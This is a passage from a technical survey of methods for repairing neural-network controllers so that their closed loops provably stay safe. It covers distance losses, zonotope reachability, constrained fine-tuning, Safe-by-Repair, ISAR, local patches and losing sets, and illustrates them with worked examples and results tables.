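$$L_u(\theta) = \sum_j \left\lVert y_j(x_j, \theta) - \hat{y}_j \right\rVert,$$

where $\theta$ now stands for all the network's weights. Minimising this loss resembles ordinary training on a list of inputs with desired outputs. After 200 passes of retraining, the tool repeats the analysis, for at most 100 rounds, until no unsafe output remains. If training data are available, an optional second term, $L_c$, penalises errors on them, and the total loss becomes $\alpha L_u + \beta L_c$ with $\alpha + \beta = 1$.

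Earlier methods penalised only the worst unsafe output. Yang and colleagues use all the corners of the unsafe region because together they describe the whole region. They also state that the worst output is always a corner, but this is not true for every unsafe set. If the outputs of one linear piece completely cover a bounded unsafe box, the corners of the overlap are the corners of the box. These corners are at distance zero from safety, so the piece adds nothing to the loss even though every point in the box is reachable. The final analysis would still detect the violation, so this flaw could stall a repair but could not produce a false certificate.

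### The ACAS Xu and rocket-lander repairs

Yang and colleagues tested the distance loss on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks replace a large lookup table. Each network takes five measurements of the relative position and motion of two aircraft and returns a score for each of five manoeuvre advisories. The networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and each should satisfy some of ten safety properties. One property is that the first advisory must not have the highest score over a given range of inputs. By exact analysis, 35 of the networks violated at least one property.

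For comparison they used ART, a method for training provably correct networks (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). It computes its loss from an over-approximation of the output set, and a variant with refinement tightens the over-approximation. Accuracy in the table is the share of 5,000 sampled inputs on which the repaired network gives the same advisory as the original.

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
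|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Distance loss alone | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Distance loss with training data | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

The distance loss alone changed about 13 advisories per network on average, while ART changed about 257. Adding training data barely improved the result, and the 99.83 percent comes from choosing the best of six parameter settings for each network. The version without training data used one setting for every network.

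Yang and colleagues attribute ART's lower accuracy to its over-approximation. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because the two methods also differ in their loss functions and training procedures, but two results support the explanation. Refinement, which tightens the over-approximation, raised ART's mean accuracy. ART also visibly changed the outputs of one network under two properties that the network already satisfied. A loose bound would cause this kind of change, as in the one-weight example.

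Exact analysis can be slow. A network with $n$ ReLU neurons can split its input set into as many as $2^n$ pieces, although a small input set is usually split into far fewer. For 33 of the networks, the repairs took 65.5 seconds on average, slightly less than the 71.4 seconds for ART. The other two have properties that cover large input ranges, and their repairs took 7,173 and 3,635 seconds, compared with 66 and 72 seconds for ART. Over-approximation can reduce the run time without making the result less precise. In the 2021 version, Yang and colleagues used it to discard pieces that were certainly safe before analysing the rest exactly, which made the analysis five times faster and halved its memory use.

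The second test used a simulated rocket that has to land on a moving barge. Its controller takes nine inputs and sets the side thrusters and the main engine's power and angle. Two properties require a correcting command when the rocket is tilted by 6 to 20 degrees and meets certain conditions on its rotation and last command. The tool used reinforcement learning here instead of the distance loss. It started new practice runs from the corners of the unsafe input region and gave every unsafe command the lowest reward seen in the original training.

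All 15 repairs succeeded, five for each of three unsafe controllers. Each took two to six rounds and about 300 to 2,630 seconds. The average reward rose in 11 repairs, by up to 8.8 percent. It fell in the other four, by up to 16.5 percent, although Yang and colleagues call these decreases trivial.

The properties constrain only the networks' outputs, so none of these results proves that an aircraft avoids a collision or that a rocket lands safely. The practice runs included the lander's motion, but they were only simulations.

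### A collision test with a gradient

Chung, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis*, also compute the exact output set, but they measure a collision without listing corners. They use *constrained zonotopes*, which are zonotopes whose factors $z$ must also satisfy linear equations. The intersection of two such sets has the same form, so the tool can test whether it is empty by solving

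$$v^* = \min_{z,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = b, \quad |z_i| \le v \text{ for all } i.$$

The factors of an ordinary zonotope stay between −1 and 1. If the equations hold only with factors outside this range, then $v^* > 1$ and the output set does not intersect the unsafe set. The loss is $1 - v^*$, so it is negative in this case.

For two intervals with centres $c_1, c_2$ and half-widths $g_1, g_2$, the solution is

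$$v^* = \frac{|c_1 - c_2|}{g_1 + g_2}.$$

In the one-weight example, the computed interval at step 3 has centre 0.998 and half-width 0.549. Zonotopes are bounded, so the engineer has to choose an upper limit for the unsafe set. If the set extends from 1.25 to 2.25, then $v^* = 0.716$ and the loss is 0.284. If it extends to 3.25, the loss is 0.192. This limit affects the size of the loss but not whether it is positive.

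The minimisation is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that solvers handle quickly. It has a solution even when the sets are apart, because $v$ can exceed 1. A plain test for a common point would have no solution in that case, and so nothing to differentiate. The linear program's solution satisfies a known system of equations, and differentiating that system gives the derivative of $v^*$ with respect to $A$ and $b$, which change with the network's weights.

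Chung and colleagues tested the loss by training a network from scratch, not by repairing one, and their test had no plant. The network, which had ten hidden neurons and about 50 parameters, learned a function with two inputs and two outputs and kept its outputs out of a forbidden square. Training took about five hours instead of 0.5 seconds, because a layer of $n$ neurons can produce $2^n$ zonotopes, or 1,024 in this case. The mean squared error rose from 0.0039 to 0.0127. Some of that increase was unavoidable because the target function enters the square.

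Four years later, two members of the team removed much of this computation in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025). They describe the output set with a single hybrid zonotope, which has one on/off factor per neuron and so grows in proportion to the network. To compute their new loss, they scale only the factors of the input set and find the smallest scale $r^*$ at which the scaled set still produces an unsafe output. The loss is $1 - r^*$.

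In an exact analysis of the one-weight loop with $\theta = 0.1$, the violations come from starts above 0.939. Shrinking the starting set around its centre to 76 percent of its width just excludes them, so $r^* = 0.76$. As training raises $\theta$, $r^*$ increases and reaches 1 at $\theta \approx 0.123$, where the whole starting set becomes safe.

The on/off factors make the gradient useless, because small changes in the weights often leave the best on/off choice and $r^*$ unchanged. Chung and Kousik therefore let those factors take any value between their two extremes when computing the gradient. This gives a looser test, which can move the weights in a poor direction. After every five updates, a solver checks the network with the true on/off factors, and training ends as soon as that exact check passes, so the looser test cannot prolong training long after the network has become safe.

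They compared both methods on the 2021 test function, starting from networks that had already learned the function but violated the constraint. This time both methods stopped as soon as the network was safe, so the older method no longer needed hours for ten neurons.

| Hidden neurons | 2021 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 s | 0.08 s |
| 20 | 1,598 s | 0.11 s |
| 30 | timed out | 0.11 s |
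| 240 | not run | 48 s |

This was a repair in the sense that it changed existing networks until they satisfied the constraint, but neither method had a loss term for the original task. Chung and Kousik report run times but not how well the repaired networks still approximated the function. For the largest network, computing gradients took almost 98 percent of the training time. The exact check took only 0.3 seconds, so checking more often could shorten the repair.

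### Penalties on the next states of the closed loop

A loss has to include the plant to act on the reachable set. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) do this one control step at a time in *Failing with Grace*. Their robot is a rectangle that moves and turns in two rooms joined by a corridor, so its state is a position and a heading. They first trained a controller to imitate 500 collision-free paths and then retrained it for safety, so their experiment is a repair of an existing controller on the closed loop.

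Their method divides the robot's free space into box-shaped cells. For every cell, interval propagation bounds the commands and then the states one step later, which gives a new box $C'$. The penalty measures how much of each new box lies outside the cells known to be safe:

$$V(C') = \mathrm{vol}(C')^{1/3} - \Big(\sum_{S} \mathrm{vol}(C' \cap S)\Big)^{1/3},$$

where $S$ runs over the safe cells. The cube root prevents the penalty for thin boxes from vanishing too quickly. The full loss is $J + \lambda_S \sum V(C')^2$, in which $J$ mainly measures the difference from the imitated commands. The weight $\lambda_S$ starts at zero and rises over 50 rounds of retraining. Between rounds, the method splits cells whose next states may be unsafe and merges cells where the extra detail has no benefit. Two of the three controllers needed only 40 to 50 percent of the cells in a uniform grid.

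If the penalty reached zero, every safe state would lead to another safe state, and the robot would stay safe indefinitely. The penalty stayed above zero for all three controllers. The volume of possible next states outside the safe cells fell by 84.6, 54.4 and 30.9 percent, while $J$ rose by 6 to 7 percent. Reaching zero is hard because cells on the edge of the free space contain some unsafe states, and the penalty vanishes only if a single step carries each of those cells entirely into safe ones. Vlantis and colleagues present the resulting map of where the robot might leave the safe set, and by how much, as a result in itself, though it does not certify that the robot is safe.

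The first two controllers had the same architecture, but the first used cells 0.1 wide in each position coordinate and the second used cells 0.25 wide. The finer division gave the larger improvement, as expected from the one-weight example, although the two runs also used different values of $\lambda_S$.

Chung and Kousik did reach this goal on a simpler plant, an object whose acceleration the controller sets. The safe set was the union of two overlapping regions of position and speed. They began with a controller that let some states leave this set and applied their loss to the states one step later. After 625 updates and 12.6 seconds, the exact check confirmed that no state in the set left it at the next step. States that start in the set therefore stay in it at every later step, though this guarantee covers only the discrete-time plant. The controller had three hidden neurons, and small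 changes to the training settings could make the method fail.

### Bounds carried through many steps

Asking every safe state to stay safe is more than a certificate for one starting set requires. The alternative is to start from that set, compute the reachable set over the whole horizon, and penalise contact with the unsafe set at any step. Chaudhury and colleagues do this with CROWN boxes over 20 to 40 steps. For a round obstacle with centre $o$ and radius $r$, their quadrotor loss includes

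$$L_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{t} \max\left(r - \lVert n_t - o \rVert,\; 0\right)^2,$$

where $n_t$ is the point of the box at step $t$ that lies nearest to the centre of the obstacle. A second term has the same form with a larger radius, so that the gradient pushes the boxes away before they touch the obstacle. The derivative passes through every step back to the weights, as in the one-weight example.

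This term has a blind spot when the boxes are very loose. If a box is large enough to contain the centre of the obstacle, the nearest point is the centre itself. The term then equals $r^2$, and moving the edges of the box slightly does not change it, so it has no gradient. Training has to rely on the other terms. One of these draws the boxes' centres towards the goal. Another adds up the volumes of all the boxes,

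$$L_{\text{vol}} = \sum_{t} \prod_{i} \left(\overline{x}_{t,i} - \underline{x}_{t,i}\right),$$

where $\underline{x}_{t,i}$ and $\overline{x}_{t,i}$ are the lower and upper ends of the box in state variable $i$. This term shrinks the boxes even where no obstacle is near.

In one experiment, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers for a simulated vehicle, giving the volume term a weight of 4 for one and 0.05 for the other. The sampled trajectories were almost identical, but the boxes were much tighter with the larger weight. The one-weight controller's boxes cannot be tightened without changing its behaviour, because $\theta$ determines both the behaviour of the loop and the width of the intervals. A network with hundreds of weights can drive the vehicle in nearly the same way with many different settings, some of which are much easier to bound. A repair might therefore remove a false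 alarm while hardly changing what the controller does. The experiment does not demonstrate such a repair, since both controllers began with random weights.

The paper's results are all for controllers trained from scratch. On the task where the linear controller's boxes hit an obstacle, a network with three hidden layers reached the goal in 24 steps, and both its trajectories and its boxes avoided the obstacles. A controller for a quadrotor with six state variables did the same over 20 steps. Its final loss was 2,382 even though its boxes also avoided the obstacles, which shows that a weighted sum of goals and penalties is a poor measure of safety, so the tool has to check the boxes against the obstacles separately.

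Exact gradients also made training faster. An earlier method estimated the gradient by changing the weights slightly and recomputing the reachable set. It took 188 seconds to train a controller for a standard test plant with two state variables, while training with gradients taken directly from the CROWN computation took 45 seconds. The earlier method also did not perform well on the vehicle task.

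Shen and Chou use a similar size penalty in DiffReach. They add it to the ordinary tracking error, which measures how far the plant strays from its planned path. They also gradually lengthen the horizon during training.

Yang and colleagues' approach of retraining on unsafe inputs also has a closed-loop version, which does not differentiate the reachable set. Kresse and colleagues built it as a baseline for their car-following plant. When the multi-step analysis reaches the unsafe set, the program collects the states from one step earlier and labels each with full braking as the desired command. It then retrains the network for 1,000 updates, drawing half of each batch from these states and half from examples of behaviour to preserve, and repeats the analysis until the controller passes for 50 steps. The analysis only finds the failing states, so its looseness cannot distort a gradient. However,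 it can still produce false alarms, which train the controller to brake where it may not need to.

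## Constrained fine-tuning that protects what already works

Kresse and colleagues' baseline mixes examples of working behaviour into the training data. This protects that behaviour only loosely, because training can lower the total loss by reducing errors on the unsafe states while errors on the working examples grow. Constrained methods require the repair to preserve the working behaviour.

Divide the starting set into pieces, and let $c_i(\theta)$ be the largest amount by which any trajectory from piece $i$ violates the requirement under the weights $\theta$, or zero if none does. The repair problem is then

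$$\min_{\theta} \; D(\theta, \theta_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(\theta) = 0 \;\text{ for all } i \in P \cup F,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $D$ measures the change, either in the weights or in the commands. $P$ contains the pieces on which the original controller succeeds, and $F$ those on which it fails. The constraints for $P$ hold at the outset, and the repair has to satisfy those for $F$ without losing them.

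### Why one repair can undo another

The one-weight controller $u = -\theta x$ shows how the two groups of constraints can conflict. As before, safety over three steps requires $\theta \ge 0.123$. The repair must also preserve a task that the original controller, with $\theta = 0.1$, already accomplishes, which is to bring the state from 0.5 to at least 0.6 by step 3. The original controller brings it to 0.666, but every increase in $\theta$ lowers that value, and the task fails once $\theta$ exceeds 0.137.

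The repaired $\theta$ must therefore be between 0.123 and 0.137. With the starting set split into eight pieces, interval analysis can certify safety at $\theta = 0.134$, which preserves the task. With four pieces, the analysis is looser and requires $\theta = 0.147$. The start at 0.5 then reaches only 0.584, short of the required 0.6, even though it had nothing to do with the violation. If the task required 0.63 instead, no value of $\theta$ would meet both the safety and task requirements, although the original controller met the task requirement.

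The two starts pass through different states, so a network with more weights could in principle give each its own commands. But retraining may not find such weights, because most weights in an ordinary network affect the commands in many states. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, warn that repeated retraining can cycle between safety properties, achieving one by undoing another.

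### Fixed penalties and growing multipliers

A fixed penalty moves the safety constraint into the loss with a chosen weight, as in Yang and colleagues' weighted sum of a safety loss and a training-data loss. A squared penalty of this kind usually stops just short of safety. For the one-weight controller, take the loss

$$(\theta - 0.1)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\, c(\theta)^2,$$

where $c$ is the amount by which the state exceeds 1.25 at step 3, computed exactly. With $\mu = 1$, the minimum leaves an excess of 0.011. With $\mu = 50$ the excess is 0.0003, which is still a violation. The slope of the squared penalty vanishes at the limit, while the first term keeps pulling $\theta$ back towards 0.1. A much larger $\mu$ shrinks the excess further, but it also makes the loss so steep in some directions that training has to take very small steps.

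A *primal-dual method* adds a second term, $\lambda c$, whose slope does not vanish at the limit. It alternates between a primal update, which minimises the loss over the network's weights with the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed, and a dual update, which raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the remaining violation. In the example, with $\mu = 1$ and $\lambda$ rising by $c$ after each round, the excess falls from 0.011 to 0.0016 and then to 0.0002. The weight approaches 0.123, the smallest change that makes the loop safe.

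Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, use this method on robots for which they have no plant equations. They first train a controller to imitate a human demonstrator. They also train a second network, the predictive model, to forecast a quantity that matters for safety, such as whether the robot is about to collide. The repair then minimises

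$$\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - \pi_0(s) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j c_j + \frac{\mu}{2} \sum_j c_j^2$$

over the demonstrated states $s$, where $\pi_0$ is the original controller and each $c_j$ is the amount by which a forecast or a command breaks a limit. (The paper writes $\lambda$ with the opposite sign.) After each round of gradient descent, the algorithm makes the updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta \sum_j c_j, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \beta \mu,$$

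so both the multiplier and the penalty weight grow while violations remain. It stops when every demonstrated state satisfies the limits.

Their first test was a wheeled robot in a simulated hospital. The demonstrator drove it from two starting positions to six goals, five times for each pair, which took half an hour. The collision model learned from three hours of random driving. Majd and colleagues list only the ten range readings as its inputs, but the command must also enter the forecast somehow, or the collision penalty would have no gradient with respect to the controller's weights. They compared the full method with a version that kept $\lambda$ at zero, on 200 test runs:

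| Controller | Runs that reached the goal | Samples without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| Penalty only | 89.8% | 92.7% |
| Penalty and multiplier | 98.1% | 97.8% |

The multiplier helped, although the comparison doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. Two safe reinforcement learning methods needed another 18 to 30 hours of simulated driving to approach the same success rate, but they were safer, with at least 99.4 percent of samples free of collisions. The repair also depended on an accurate collision model, since fewer than 90 percent of runs reached their goals when the model was less than 96 percent accurate.

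The second test used a real powered ankle prosthesis, with limits on either the predicted heel pressure or how fast the ankle angle could change. On held-out data, the repair fixed at least 99 percent of the unsafe samples. On data that had been safe before the repair, Majd and colleagues found that the controller's error in predicting the demonstrated ankle angles rose by 2, 30 and 7 percent in the three versions of the task. The deviation term limited these increases but did not prevent them.

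The stopping rule covers only the demonstrated states, and about 2 percent of the samples in the hospital test were still unsafe. Majd and colleagues suggest running a reachability tool afterwards to check the limits over a whole region of states and adding any violations to the training data, but they do not report doing this. For the hospital robot, the check would cover the controller and the collision model, which are both networks. A closed-loop certificate would still need equations for how the robot moves.

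### Hard constraints on the weights: Safe-by-Repair

A hard constraint excludes unsafe weights instead of penalising them. In earlier work, Majd's group changed one layer of a network by solving an optimisation problem with binary variables, which guaranteed safe outputs for the samples included in the problem. Safe-by-Repair uses the plant equations to protect a whole set of initial states.

The method requires a particular architecture, the *two-level lattice network*. For a single command, it computes

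$$\pi(x) = \max_{j} \; \min_{i \in s_j} \; (w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The network evaluates a list of linear functions, takes the smallest value within each group $s_j$, and outputs the largest of these minima. At any state, the command comes from one of these functions. Its weights are stored in a single row of the first layer that no other function uses, so the repair method can directly find the row responsible for a bad command. In an ordinary network, the same neurons contribute to many linear pieces.

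Santa Cruz and colleagues assume that a verifier has proved a set $X_{\text{safe}}$ of starting states safe for $T$ steps, and that one counterexample is known, a state outside $X_{\text{safe}}$ from which the plant enters the unsafe set. The repair must make the smallest total change to the weights that keeps $X_{\text{safe}}$ safe and makes the next state after the counterexample safe.

To protect $X_{\text{safe}}$, they bound how far the plant can travel from it. Let $\beta$ be the longest possible first step from a state in $X_{\text{safe}}$, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, which means that one step increases the distance between two states at most $L$ times. The second step is then at most $\beta L$ long, the third at most $\beta L^2$, and so on. After $T$ steps, the distance from the start is at most

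$$\beta \sum_{k=0}^{T} L^k,$$

with one more term than necessary. If this is less than the distance between $X_{\text{safe}}$ and the unsafe set, no trajectory from $X_{\text{safe}}$ can reach the unsafe set in time. Both $\beta$ and $L$ grow with the size of the network's weights, so the safety condition becomes a cap on the size of each linear function.

The repair then solves two optimisation problems in sequence. The local problem changes only the linear function active at the counterexample, making the smallest change that keeps the next state safe and respects the caps. After this change, the network may no longer select that function at the counterexample. The global problem therefore adjusts the other functions, again within the caps, so that the repaired one is the smallest in its group and larger than the minimum of every other group. Both problems are convex in the cases that Santa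 Cruz and colleagues consider, so standard solvers can find the best solution efficiently.

The demonstration used a simulated car that moves at 0.3 m/s, and the controller sets only its turning rate. The unsafe set is every position with a $y$-coordinate above 3 metres. The network had 50 linear functions in ten groups, and 25 of its 1,850 training examples had been corrupted to create a fault. From $y = 2.999$ metres and a heading of 0.2 radians, the original controller turned the car further towards the boundary, and the car crossed it after two steps. The repair took 8.4 seconds in total. At the counterexample, the repaired function turns the car away at about 9.9 radians per second, and the car stayed out of the unsafe set in a 50-step simulation.

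The example is a weak test of preservation. With the reported values $\beta = 0.0865$, $L = 1.42$ and $T = 7$, the bound allows a travel distance of 3.20, just under the 3.25 metres that separate the two sets. But the car covers only 3 millimetres per step, so it would need more than 1,000 steps to cross that gap under any controller, and no repair could have made $X_{\text{safe}}$ unsafe within seven steps. The published numbers also conflict, because the repaired function's constant term of −9.78 by itself gives $\beta \ge 0.0978$, which exceeds the cap. The formal method also covers only counterexamples that fail at the next step, but this one fails after two, because a turn affects the car's position only one step later.

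Santa Cruz and colleagues propose alternating between repair and verification, so that each new controller is safe at strictly more states than the last. This requires adding each repaired state to the protected set. In the car example, the repaired state lies 1 millimetre from the unsafe set, which is less than the car travels in one step. No weights can satisfy the distance bound for such a state, so it can't be protected, and a later repair could undo this one.

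### ISAR: searching without breaking verified starts

Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), the method of Lu and colleagues, works on ordinary networks and protects many starting regions at once. It first divides the starting set into small boxes and runs the verifier Verisig on each. It also simulates 100 random starts from every box. Each box then falls into one of three groups:

- Verisig has proved it, so the repair must protect it.
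- At least one sampled start fails, so the repair should fix it.
- No sampled start fails, but Verisig could not prove it. The algorithm neither protects nor repairs these boxes.

ISAR measures success with a *robustness score* $\rho$, which is negative if a run fails and otherwise gives the margin by which it succeeds. For an underwater vehicle that must keep between two distances from a pipe, the score is the smallest margin to either limit during the run. The algorithm takes one failing box at a time, beginning with the one that looks easiest, and tries to maximise

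$$e(\theta) = \underset{\text{box to repair}}{\operatorname{mean}} \; \rho(s, \theta) \;+\; \lambda \, \underset{\text{protected boxes}}{\operatorname{mean}} \; \log \rho(s, \theta)$$

over the sampled starts $s$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The logarithm acts as a barrier, because it falls steeply as a protected run's margin approaches zero.

The search method is *simulated annealing*. At each iteration, it adds a little random noise to all the weights and computes the change $\Delta e$ in the score. It accepts changes that improve the score and sometimes ones that worsen it, so that the search can escape poor local solutions. As a parameter called the temperature, $\tau$, falls over time, the search becomes less likely to accept a worse score. ISAR also rejects the new weights, whatever their score, if any sampled start in a protected box fails. A box becomes protected once none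 of its samples fail. Verisig checks all the boxes again at the end, since running it at every iteration would take far too long.

The published acceptance rule appears to have a sign error. When the aim is to maximise $e$, the probability of accepting a deterioration should be $\exp(\Delta e / \tau)$, but the 2023 paper has $\exp(-\Delta e / \tau)$. For $\Delta e = -0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, the correct formula gives 0.90 and the printed one gives 1.11, which is not a probability. As printed, the rule would accept every deterioration that passes the safeguard. The journal version, *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025), repeats the formula in both the text and the algorithm. The error may exist only in print. If the code contains it too, it would affect how well the search finds repairs but not the protection of verified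 boxes, which relies on the safeguard and the final verification.

Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on the underwater vehicle, with 2,000 boxes, and on Mountain Car, with 900. Mountain Car is a standard reinforcement-learning problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth until it can climb a hill.

| Boxes | Vehicle, before | Vehicle, after | Mountain Car, before | Mountain Car, after |
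|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 141 | 173 | 366 | 469 |
| No failure found, not verified | 963 | 1,661 | 11 | 21 |
| Failure found | 896 | 166 | 523 | 410 |

They report that ISAR repaired 81.4 percent of the failing regions for the vehicle (730 of 896 boxes) and 23.5 percent for Mountain Car (123 of 523). A box counts as repaired if at least one of its 100 sampled starts had failed before the repair and none did afterwards. This does not prove that the box is safe, because a box in which 2 percent of starts still fail would pass the test about 13 percent of the time.

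The rows for verified boxes show how many repairs have a proof. The vehicle gained only 32 verified boxes, so at most 32 of its 730 repairs, or about 4 percent, have one. Mountain Car gained 103, and the totals imply that at least 102 of its 123 repairs have a proof. By this stricter count, ISAR did much better on Mountain Car, even though its headline percentage was lower there.

No verified box lost its proof in either test. The constraint did not cover the middle group, where no failure had been found, because Verisig had been unable to verify those boxes. In Mountain Car, repairing 123 boxes should have left 400 failing, but 410 failed. The repair must therefore have broken ten of the 11 boxes in the middle group.

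Lu and colleagues tested two variants of ISAR to see what the search and the safeguard contribute. The first replaced the random search with gradient steps of three different sizes. Every step made at least one protected start fail, so this variant changed nothing. The second ran the annealing without the barrier and the safeguard. For the vehicle, it repaired as many boxes as ISAR but lost the proofs of 9 verified ones. For Mountain Car, it repaired 189 boxes instead of 123 and finished with more verified boxes, 485 against 469, but lost 29 existing proofs. Whether that is better depends on whether an operator already relies on the earlier proofs.

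Protection also takes up most of the search time, because the algorithm has to simulate every protected sample at every iteration. In the journal version, removing it cut the repair time from 1,560 to 27 seconds for the vehicle and from 360 to 15 seconds for Mountain Car. Verification takes much longer in total. It averages 360 seconds per box for the vehicle and 1,975 for Mountain Car, so one pass over all the boxes needs about 200 processor-hours for the vehicle and nearly 500 for Mountain Car, and ISAR makes two passes.

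### Local patches instead of shared weights

Another way to avoid side effects is to leave the original weights alone and add a correction that acts only where the network is wrong. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, do this for ReLU networks with a method called REASSURE. It builds a small patch network for a linear region $A$, a set of inputs on which the original network is a single linear function. A *support network* keeps the patch fully active on $A$ and makes it fall quickly to zero outside, at a rate controlled by a parameter $\gamma$.

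In one dimension, a suitable support function is

$$s(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \gamma\, d(x)\right),$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to $A$. With $\gamma = 100$, it falls from 1 to 0 within a distance of 0.01. The repaired network outputs the original value plus the correction multiplied by $s(x)$.

Fu and Li prove that their method always finds a solution to the repair problems they define, and that the repaired network satisfies its specification, a set of inputs and the outputs allowed for them. They also prove that if $\gamma$ is sufficiently large, the output does not change on any linear region that does not touch $A$, and neighbouring regions that were correct stay correct. A later patch for another region cannot make an earlier patched region incorrect again.

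These guarantees cover only the network's outputs. In a closed loop, a patch can also change trajectories that start far outside the patched region. Suppose the one-weight controller with $\theta = 0.1$ gets a patch that lowers the command by 0.07 for states between 0.93 and 1. The start at $x = 1$ now reaches 1.246 at step 3 instead of 1.331, and every start from 0.5 to 1 stays within the limit. But a start at 0.9, where the command is unchanged, moves to 0.99 after one step and enters the patched region. It then reaches 1.12 at step 3 instead of 1.20. This change is harmless if the only requirement is to stay below 1.25, but it would break a task that needed the state to be at least 1.15 by then.

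A patch leaves a trajectory unchanged if the trajectory never enters a state where the patch is active. An engineer can check this with the reachable sets from the earlier proof. If those sets avoid the patched region, including the narrow band where the patch fades out, the proof remains valid. Otherwise, the tool has to check the closed loop again.

Patches can also make that analysis harder. The correction of 0.07 fades out over a distance of 0.01, so the command changes by 7 for each unit of $x$ in that band, compared with 0.1 elsewhere. The analysis will usually give loose bounds for a reachable set that straddles the band. Safe-by-Repair's cap on $L$ would limit such slopes, but REASSURE's locality guarantee depends on steep slopes. Kresse and colleagues avoid the band by patching controllers made of logic circuits, whose commands already change abruptly between cells.

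### Guaranteed and encouraged preservation

Keeping changes to the network small does not guarantee that verified behavior survives. Lu and colleagues' 2025 comparison included a method that penalizes distance from the original weights and the earlier single-layer method from Majd's group. Both learn from successful trajectories supplied by a planning program. On the underwater vehicle, neither method broke a verified box. On Mountain Car, they broke about 90 percent of the verified boxes and repaired only 6.7 and 4.8 percent of the failing ones. The training data were poor, since the planner had fixed only 2 of 8,173 failing starts, but the penalty still did not prevent the damage. A reinforcement-learning method repaired 23.9 percent of the failing boxes, about as many as ISAR, but lost the proofs of 89.1 percent of the verified ones.

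| Method | What it protects | Strength of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty or multiplier | Commands on sampled states | Encouraged |
| Safe-by-Repair | One verified starting set over a fixed horizon | Guaranteed if the new weights respect the caps |
| ISAR | All verified starting boxes | Enforced on samples, then proved or refuted by the verifier |
| REASSURE | Network outputs away from the patch | Guaranteed for outputs but not for trajectories |

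Only Safe-by-Repair guarantees, before any new verification, that repair keeps already safe starting sets safe in closed loop. Its bounds are so coarse that they suit short horizons and starting sets far from unsafe states. ISAR gives no such guarantee, so a protected box could fail the final check even though all its samples pass. In that case, Lu and colleagues suggest using more samples or a stronger barrier.

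An engineer can still use any of these methods safely by keeping the original controller and rejecting a repair if a property proved for the original can no longer be proved. This rule works equally well after plain retraining, but each rejected attempt requires another full verification, and the verifier's result does not identify which weights to leave unchanged in the next attempt.

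## Why a violation must be repaired many steps earlier

A repair must protect the commands that work and also identify which commands to change. Changing the command issued just before a violation often doesn't help, because by then no command can prevent the violation.

### The last moment to brake

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s from 60 metres away. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds. The controller lets the car coast, so the car covers 2 metres per step and hits the obstacle at step 30.

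Braking at rate $b$ from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2b$, here 40 metres. The gap shrinks to 40 metres at step 10, so full braking has to begin by then.

| Full braking begins | Gap at that step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step 29 | 2 m | Hits the obstacle at 19.5 m/s |
| Step 20 | 20 m | Hits at 14.1 m/s |
| Step 11 | 38 m | Hits at 4.5 m/s |
| Step 10 | 40 m | Stops just at the obstacle |
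| Step 5 | 50 m | Stops 10 m short |

Correcting the last command before the crash reduces the impact speed by only 0.5 m/s. The command that needs changing comes 19 steps earlier, when the car is still 40 metres from the obstacle.

### Losing sets and controlled invariant sets

Let $p$ be the gap and $v$ the closing speed, counted as positive here, and let a state be unsafe if $p < 0$. The losing set, from which no sequence of commands avoids the unsafe set, contains every state with

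$$p < \frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

A car that is still coasting at step 11 has a gap of 38 metres and is already in this set.

The remaining states, with $p \ge v^2/10$, form a *controlled invariant set*, which is a set of safe states where some available command always keeps the system in the set. Full braking does this here because it keeps $p - v^2/10$ constant until the car stops.

An engineer does not need the largest such set. If the engineer assumes that the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the condition becomes $p \ge v^2/8$. This smaller set is also controlled invariant, and the car has to start braking at 50 metres. Overestimating the deceleration is dangerous, because assuming 6 m/s² gives a stopping distance of 33.3 metres, and a car that starts braking there will hit the obstacle.

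Once the losing set is known, the controller can be checked one step at a time. Holding a braking rate $a$ for one step is acceptable if the next state lies outside the losing set:

$$p - 0.1\,v + 0.005\,a \;\ge\; \frac{(v - 0.1\,a)^2}{10}.$$

At 20 m/s, coasting passes this test at 42 metres. At 41 metres the car must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres only full braking passes. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer derived a rule of the same form for two cars. A verifier can also treat the losing set as the unsafe set. The overlap then appears at step 11 instead of step 30, immediately after the command that caused it, so the repair needs to look only one step ahead.

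Kresse and colleagues point out that this moves the difficulty into finding the losing set. The standard computation works backward from the unsafe set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = \mathcal{U}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{k+1} = \mathcal{L}_k \cup \{x : f(x, a) \in \mathcal{L}_k \text{ for every available } a\},$$

where $f$ gives the state one step later. The backward analysis of a fixed controller has to consider only one command per state, but this one has to consider all of them. With 100 grid values per variable, the car has 10,000 states and a quadrotor with 12 variables has $10^{24}$. The computation can also need many rounds. A car at 20 m/s and 39.9 metres still hits the obstacle under full braking, but only after 3.8 seconds, so it takes about 38 rounds to identify that state as losing. As with exact reachable sets, the problem is undecidable in general.

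### Carrying a loss through many steps

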